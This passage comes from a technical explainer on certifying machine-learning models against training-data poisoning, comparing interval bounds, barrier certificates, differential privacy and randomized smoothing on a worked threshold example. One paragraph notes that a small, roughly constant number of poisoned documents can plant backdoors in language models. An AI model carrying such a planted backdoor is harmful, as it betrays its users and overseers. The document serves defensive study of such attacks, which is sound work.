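These differences are harmless for the threshold. If rounding changes θ by at most 10⁻⁷ at each step, the total effect never exceeds 10⁻⁶, because each step shrinks the earlier errors by a tenth. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because training them can amplify small differences. Libraries provide deterministic modes that prevent this variation but usually run more slowly.

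A verifier could instead add the possible rounding error to the box at every step, but with plain intervals this error also compounds. In the threshold example, an error of 10⁻⁷ per step would widen the computed range to about ±190 after 200 steps, even without an attacker. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not account for rounding and expect the effect to be negligible, which is reasonable for short runs on small networks. The mixed-integer solvers also work to small numerical tolerances, so their computed answers may not be exact even when the equations are.

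The models that most need certificates are far beyond what these methods can handle. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. A guarantee for such a model should therefore assume a limit on the number of altered documents rather than on their share of the data, as AGT and partition aggregation already do.

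Neither method is practical at that scale. Interval bounds would have to stay tight enough to be useful over many thousands of training steps through a deep network. Partition aggregation needs at least 2n models to tolerate n flipped votes, so protecting against 100 poisoned documents would take at least 200 separately trained language models, each trained on no more than about 0.5% of the text.

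## Can one guarantee cover both the attacker and the randomness of training?

A single statement can contain both a "for every" and a probability:

for every D′ in 𝒯(D): the probability, over ω, that M(D′, ω) is safe is at least ρ

A trained model is "safe" if it has the property of interest, such as a positive label for x = 1.8 or a test accuracy above 80%. The attacker picks the worst dataset allowed, and then the seed is drawn at random.

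Three methods aim to guarantee robustness against both the attacker and the randomness of training. Differential privacy and smoothing over the training data can provide this guarantee, but the developer has to add noise to training. Barrier certificates leave training unchanged, but for neural networks, researchers have checked the certificates' conditions only on samples, which falls well short of a proof for every dataset.

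### The threshold with random draws and moved points

In the threshold example, no guarantee can cover every seed, even without an attacker. If the last 22 draws all pick the point 2, θ ends above 1.8 from any starting value of 0 or more. The chance of this is about 1 in 18 trillion, but a guarantee for every seed must account for it. A fixed-seed certificate, such as one from Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), covers only one seed.

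If an attacker can move each of the four points by up to 0.1, the average of the points is at most 1.1, so the expected value of θ never exceeds 1.1 in a run that starts at 0. The standard deviation of the original points is √0.5, or about 0.707, and the attacker can raise it by at most 0.1, to 0.807. The variance of the points is therefore at most 0.651, and the long-run variance formula limits the variance of θ to at most 0.1 × 0.651/1.9 = 0.0343.

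Cantelli's inequality says that a quantity with variance v exceeds its mean by a or more with probability at most

v/(v + a²)

Here a = 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, which gives 0.065. So for every dataset the attacker can make, x = 1.8 gets a positive label with probability at least 0.93. Without an attacker, the same argument gives 0.96.

### Barrier certificates for training

This calculation works because the mean and variance of θ have simple formulas. For models without such formulas, Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, use barrier certificates from control theory. Engineers use these to show that a machine, such as a robot, stays out of dangerous states despite random disturbances. Taheri and Zamani treat training as such a system, with the parameter vector as the state, the poisoned data as the input, and the random draws as the disturbance.

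The certificate is a nonnegative function B(θ, t) of the parameters and the training step. For a run of T steps, it must meet three conditions.

- **Start:** B(θ, 0) ≤ 1 − ρ for every allowed initial θ.
- **End:** B(θ, T) ≥ 1 for every unsafe θ.
- **Step:** from every θ and for every allowed perturbation of the data, the average of B(θ′, t) over the random draw is at most B(θ, t − 1), where θ′ is the result of the step.

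The proof applies Markov's inequality to B. B starts at 1 − ρ or less, and the step condition prevents its average over all seeds from rising, so that average is still at most 1 − ρ after T steps. B is at least 1 for every unsafe run and never below 0, so the share of unsafe runs is also at most 1 − ρ. The argument fails if B can be negative, because negative values could offset the unsafe runs.

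For the threshold, one valid choice at the last step is

B(θ, T) = (θ + 0.1)/1.9

This function is never negative, because θ cannot fall below −0.1, and it reaches 1 at θ = 1.8. At earlier steps, let B be the highest average that the attacker can force by step T. From θ = 0 this is at most 1.2/1.9 = 0.63, so the certificate proves only ρ = 0.37. A steeper function proves a much higher ρ. If B is exp(11(θ − 1.8)) at the last step and a standard bound on that function's average at earlier steps, its starting value is about 0.021 and ρ is about 0.98. Both certificates are correct, but it is hard to find a B that proves a useful ρ.

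B depends on t because an untrained network fails almost any accuracy test, so the initial parameters are usually unsafe. The end condition applies only at step T, which allows B to be small at the start. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier version of the method, in which B does not depend on t and the conditions use no averages. B must be at most 0 on the initial parameters and positive on the unsafe ones, and no update may take B from 0 or less to a positive value. This version keeps the initial parameters out of the unsafe set by comparing the poisoned run with a clean run at the same step, since both networks perform at about chance level at the start.

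Barrier certificates have one clear advantage over methods that enclose the reachable parameters. They can define "unsafe" in terms of accuracy on the whole test set, so the attacker has to use the same dataset against every test example. Certified accuracy from AGT allows the attacker a different dataset for each example.

The step condition averages over the next draw given only the current parameters, which is correct if the draws are independent. In ordinary training with shuffled data, B would also have to depend on the examples left in the current pass.

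Some uses of barrier certificates relax the step condition. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a common version in which the average value of B after a step may be as high as aB + b, for constants a and b. With a = 1, the average can rise by b at each step, so the failure probability over T steps is at most the starting value of B plus bT. For b = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the bT term adds one percentage point to the bound.

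### Can anyone verify the conditions for a neural network?

In small control problems, a computer can prove that the conditions hold everywhere. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) restricts B to polynomials, so that a convex program can search for one, using sums of squares to prove that expressions are non-negative. The paper also reports that letting B change with time gives tighter bounds than existing methods. But the larger networks below have 11 million variables, and a quadratic polynomial in that many variables has about 60 trillion coefficients.

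Taheri and Zamani instead represent B by a neural network and check the conditions on sampled scenarios. They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The 2025 version uses the same three datasets and shows how the sampling works. It uses the deterministic conditions, so its figures do not measure ρ.

Taheri and colleagues trained 1,500 to 5,000 models on data poisoned at various strengths, each from new initial parameters, and labelled each final model safe or unsafe by its test accuracy. They then used these examples to train a network with four to seven layers to act as B. Finally, they generated 200 to 2,500 new runs and reduced the claimed radius until the conditions held on all of them.

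| Dataset and model | Attack used in the samples | Accuracy to maintain | Radius in trial runs | Certified radius | Violation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 1.2 million parameters | Gradient attack on all examples, ℓ∞ | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected, 3.2 million | Backdoor in 10% of examples, ℓ∞ | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet, 11 million | Gradient attack on 90% of examples, ℓ2 | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
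| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 11 million | Bullseye Polytope attack on 20% of examples, ℓ2 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |

The radius in trial runs is the largest poisoning strength at which the sampled models still had the required accuracy. The certified radii are close to it and much larger than those of previous methods. For example, 0.13 is 1,300 times FullCert's radius of 0.0001 on two MNIST digits.

Most of this difference comes from what the certificates prove. The violation share in the last column is a second layer of probability, separate from ρ. Suppose that more than a share ν of all scenarios violate the conditions. The chance that m independent scenarios all meet them is then below

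(1 − ν)ᵐ

For m = 1,800 and ν = 0.5%, this probability is about 1 in 10,000, so Taheri and colleagues claim with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of scenarios violate the conditions. Fewer samples give a weaker claim. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 scenarios, the upper limit on the share of violations rose to 4.5%.

The guarantee is weaker than "every perturbation" suggests, because the main theorem's proof in the appendix allows exceptions on a small fraction of the poisoning scenarios, measured under the distribution that generated the samples. An attacker does not draw from that distribution, so if 0.5% of the poisoned datasets ruin the model, an attacker who finds one of them can use it every time.

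The samples are still more informative than random noise because real attack programs produced them. They are good evidence that those attacks fail at those strengths. Taheri and colleagues go further and call the method agnostic to the attack and to the share of poisoned examples. The definition of a barrier certificate justifies that claim, but the sampled check doesn't, because runs with backdoors in 10% of the examples provide no statistical evidence about a different attack that poisons all of them.

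The sampled check also does little to support the step-by-step argument. It samples parameters only from the beginning and end of each run, so it doesn't test the step condition in between. Fresh training runs would support much the same claim without B. If 1,800 poisoned models all finish above 90% accuracy, the formula gives the same 0.5% limit on the share of such runs that fail. A barrier adds something only when a proof establishes its conditions, or when the check covers more than final accuracy.

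The problem also arises outside training. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* starts from the observation that a barrier learned from data may fail globally even if it looks sound on that data.

Total run times for the experiments ranged from 13 to 138 minutes. The longest involved at least 1,700 CIFAR-10 networks on a laptop, or at most five seconds per network. Either the training runs were very short or the reported times exclude some of them.

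### Differential privacy as protection against poisoning

Differential privacy gives a guarantee for every dataset without a barrier function or any analysis of the network. It limits how much replacing one record can change the probability of any outcome, including "the model labels this image wrongly" or "the test accuracy is below 80%".

Suppose a private training method fails with probability p on the original data. Replace the altered records one at a time, and each replacement multiplies the failure probability by at most exp(ε_DP). After k replacements it is at most

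exp(kε_DP) p

For ε_DP = 0.5, k = 4 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.074, so ρ = 0.926. The proof holds whatever the attacker writes in the four records, whereas a certificate for bounded changes does not cover an image that the attacker has replaced entirely.

If the additive allowance in the definition is 0.00001 per record, the four replacements add about 0.0001 to the failure probability, which hardly matters here.

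The bound grows exponentially with the number of altered records, so the method only works for small numbers of them. In this example, the bound is 0.9 for nine altered records and exceeds 1 for ten. To keep the failure probability below one half with 100 altered records, ε_DP would have to be below 0.04, a very strict privacy requirement.

The randomness of ordinary SGD does not provide this protection. If an attacker replaces one of the four threshold points with 1,000,000, thresholds that had zero probability on the original data become likely, and no finite factor can bound that increase. The standard private version of SGD clips each example's gradient, which limits the effect of any one record, and adds normally distributed noise to every step, which makes the possible results from different datasets overlap. Taheri and colleagues object that certificates of this type are conservative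 because they rely on privacy guarantees, and that the noise can reduce accuracy on clean data.

The developer also has to know p, and can estimate it by training the model repeatedly with different seeds and counting the failures. To show that p is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, 299 runs must all succeed. The guarantee still covers every perturbation, because the sampling is only over the seeds and the noise, which the attacker does not choose, and the step from p to the poisoned datasets is proved.

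A majority vote among models can turn the probability into a fixed answer. If each private model gives the wrong label with probability 0.1, altering three records can raise that probability to at most 0.45 when ε_DP = 0.5, so the right label still has a majority among all the models that training could produce.

### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing also takes a vote, but it works with any training method. The version that defends against poisoning adds noise to the training data instead of the test input and trains a new model on each noisy copy.

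AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) presents this extension and applies it to attackers who flip training labels. The method certifies individual predictions. The article recommends these certificates for sensitive decisions such as loans and parole, where an applicant may want proof that nobody altered the training data to force the outcome.

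For two classes, the procedure flips every training label independently with probability q, trains a model and records its prediction for x. It repeats this many times and returns the most common prediction. Suppose q = 0.4 and 90% of the models vote for the winning label. If an attacker has flipped one training label, any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most

(1 − q)/q = 1.5

times as likely as before. One flip can therefore raise the losing vote from 10% to at most 15%. Repeating this argument gives 34% after three flips and 51% after four, so it certifies three. The reasoning is the same as for differential privacy, with ε_DP = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

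An exact calculation certifies ten flips from the same vote. Of the ten labels that an attacker flips, an average of four have the attacker's value after the noise if there was no attack, and six if there was. These counts vary a lot between noisy copies, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. In the worst case, the models that vote wrongly are those trained on the copies with the highest counts. Their share of the vote then rises from 10% to 48%, and the prediction stays the same. An eleventh flip could raise it to 53%. The simpler argument is looser because it applies the full factor of 1.5 to every flip, as if the noise always helped the attacker.

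A model trained with 40% of its labels flipped may perform badly, and the vote may require training thousands of models. Linear least-squares classifiers avoid this repeated training. Their score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so the developer can bound the vote directly from the weights.

Random subsampling protects against records that the attacker replaces completely. Suppose every model trains on a random sample that includes each record with probability 1%. If an attacker replaces 50 records, about 60.5% of the samples contain none of them, and the models trained on those samples are unaffected. The vote for any label can change by at most 39.5 percentage points, so a label with 90% of the vote keeps its majority. With 51 replacements, this argument no longer guarantees a majority. Partition aggregation uses the same idea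 with fixed parts of the data instead of random samples.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies robustness against backdoors using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For smoothing in general, the two distributions are those of the noisy training data with and without the attack. The closer they are, the less the vote can change.

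Smoothing covers the training seed without changing the proof. If each model in the vote is trained with a new random seed, the vote share averages over seeds as well as noise. The only randomness left in the prediction comes from using a finite number of models, and a confidence interval for the vote share accounts for it, as in test-time smoothing.

The 2025 barrier paper compares its radii with those of RAB, an earlier smoothing defence against backdoors. At 80% accuracy on MNIST, the barrier method certified a radius of 0.15 and RAB certified 0.10. At 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.12 and 0.05. The radii are not directly comparable, because RAB's covers every perturbation of the kind it considers, up to the confidence of its vote, whereas the barrier method's leaves out a share of the sampled scenarios.

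### If the attacker knows the seed

The combined guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses the data without knowing the seed. Against an attacker who knows it, the developer needs a stronger statement:

the probability, over ω, that M(D′, ω) is safe for every D′ in 𝒯(D) is at least ρ

Suppose there are ten equally likely seeds and ten allowed datasets, and each dataset ruins the model under exactly one seed, which is different for each dataset. Each dataset is safe with probability 90%, so the combined guarantee holds with ρ = 0.9. An attacker who knows the seed can always pick the dataset that ruins the model, so the stronger statement holds only with ρ = 0.

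The threshold example with all four points movable by 0.1 is an exception. Raising every point is the worst attack under any order of draws, so knowing the order doesn't help the attacker. It does help if the attacker can move only one point, by up to 0.4. Over the first two steps from θ = 0, an attacker who must guess which point to move raises the threshold by 0.019 on average, while one who knows the draws moves the last point drawn and raises the threshold by at least 0.04.

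Published training code often contains a fixed seed. The proofs for differential privacy and smoothing don't apply to a run that uses it, because an attacker who reads the seed can predict the noise. A developer who wants these guarantees should keep the seed secret and draw it after the data are final.

Fixed-seed certificates, such as those of Sosnin and colleagues, don't require the seed to be secret. They can also provide evidence for the stronger statement. If a sound verifier certifies the model under each of 100 randomly chosen seeds, then with 95% confidence it would certify the model under at least 97% of all seeds. Only the claim about seeds is statistical, because each certificate is a proof that covers every dataset the attacker could produce. AGT is fast enough to make computing 100 certificates practical for small models.

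Choosing among models trained with different seeds weakens a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each safe with probability at least 0.99, and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. The chance that at least one of the ten is unsafe can be as high as 10%, and the attacker may have arranged for an unsafe model to score best. Without further checks, the chosen model is guaranteed to be safe only with probability at least 0.90.

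### If the attacker reacts during training

Some systems keep learning from data that users supply, so an attacker can watch the model and adapt. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* models this learning as a chain in which the current parameters depend on all the earlier ones and on the data received. It treats the attacker's choices as moves in a game to make the model less accurate.

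Suppose an attacker supplies the training point with probability 10% at each step of the threshold example. The point must lie between 0 and 2, and the attacker wants to keep θ away from its correct value of 1. The best fixed plan is to send the same extreme value every time. Always sending 2 raises the long-run average squared distance between θ and 1 to 0.038, from 0.026 without an attack. An attacker who sees θ can raise it to roughly 0.045 by sending 2 when θ is above 1 and 0 when it is below.

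A certificate can cover every such strategy at once. Let u = θ − 1. Whatever the attacker sends, one step gives

average of u′² ≤ 0.81 × (average of u²) + 0.018 × (average of |u|) + 0.0055

The middle term is the most the attacker can gain by reacting to θ. The average of |u| is at most the square root of the average of u², so the long-run average squared distance cannot exceed 0.050, whatever the attacker does.

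*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) builds a certificate of this type for adaptive poisoning of models with many parameters. It replaces u² with a quadratic function of the parameters, and an optimizer chooses the coefficients. A condition on a matrix ensures the bound holds for every point the attacker might add. The matrix has twice as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for an 11-million-parameter network it would have about 480 trillion entries.

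A proved barrier certificate also covers attackers who adapt during training. Its step condition holds from every θ and for every allowed perturbation, so the attacker can change the perturbation at each step after seeing the current parameters, as long as they do so before that step's random draw. AGT's bounds cover an even stronger attacker, who can alter different examples in every batch with full knowledge of the order. The definition of differential privacy and the smoothing proofs above compare datasets fixed before training, so neither covers an adaptive attacker without further argument.
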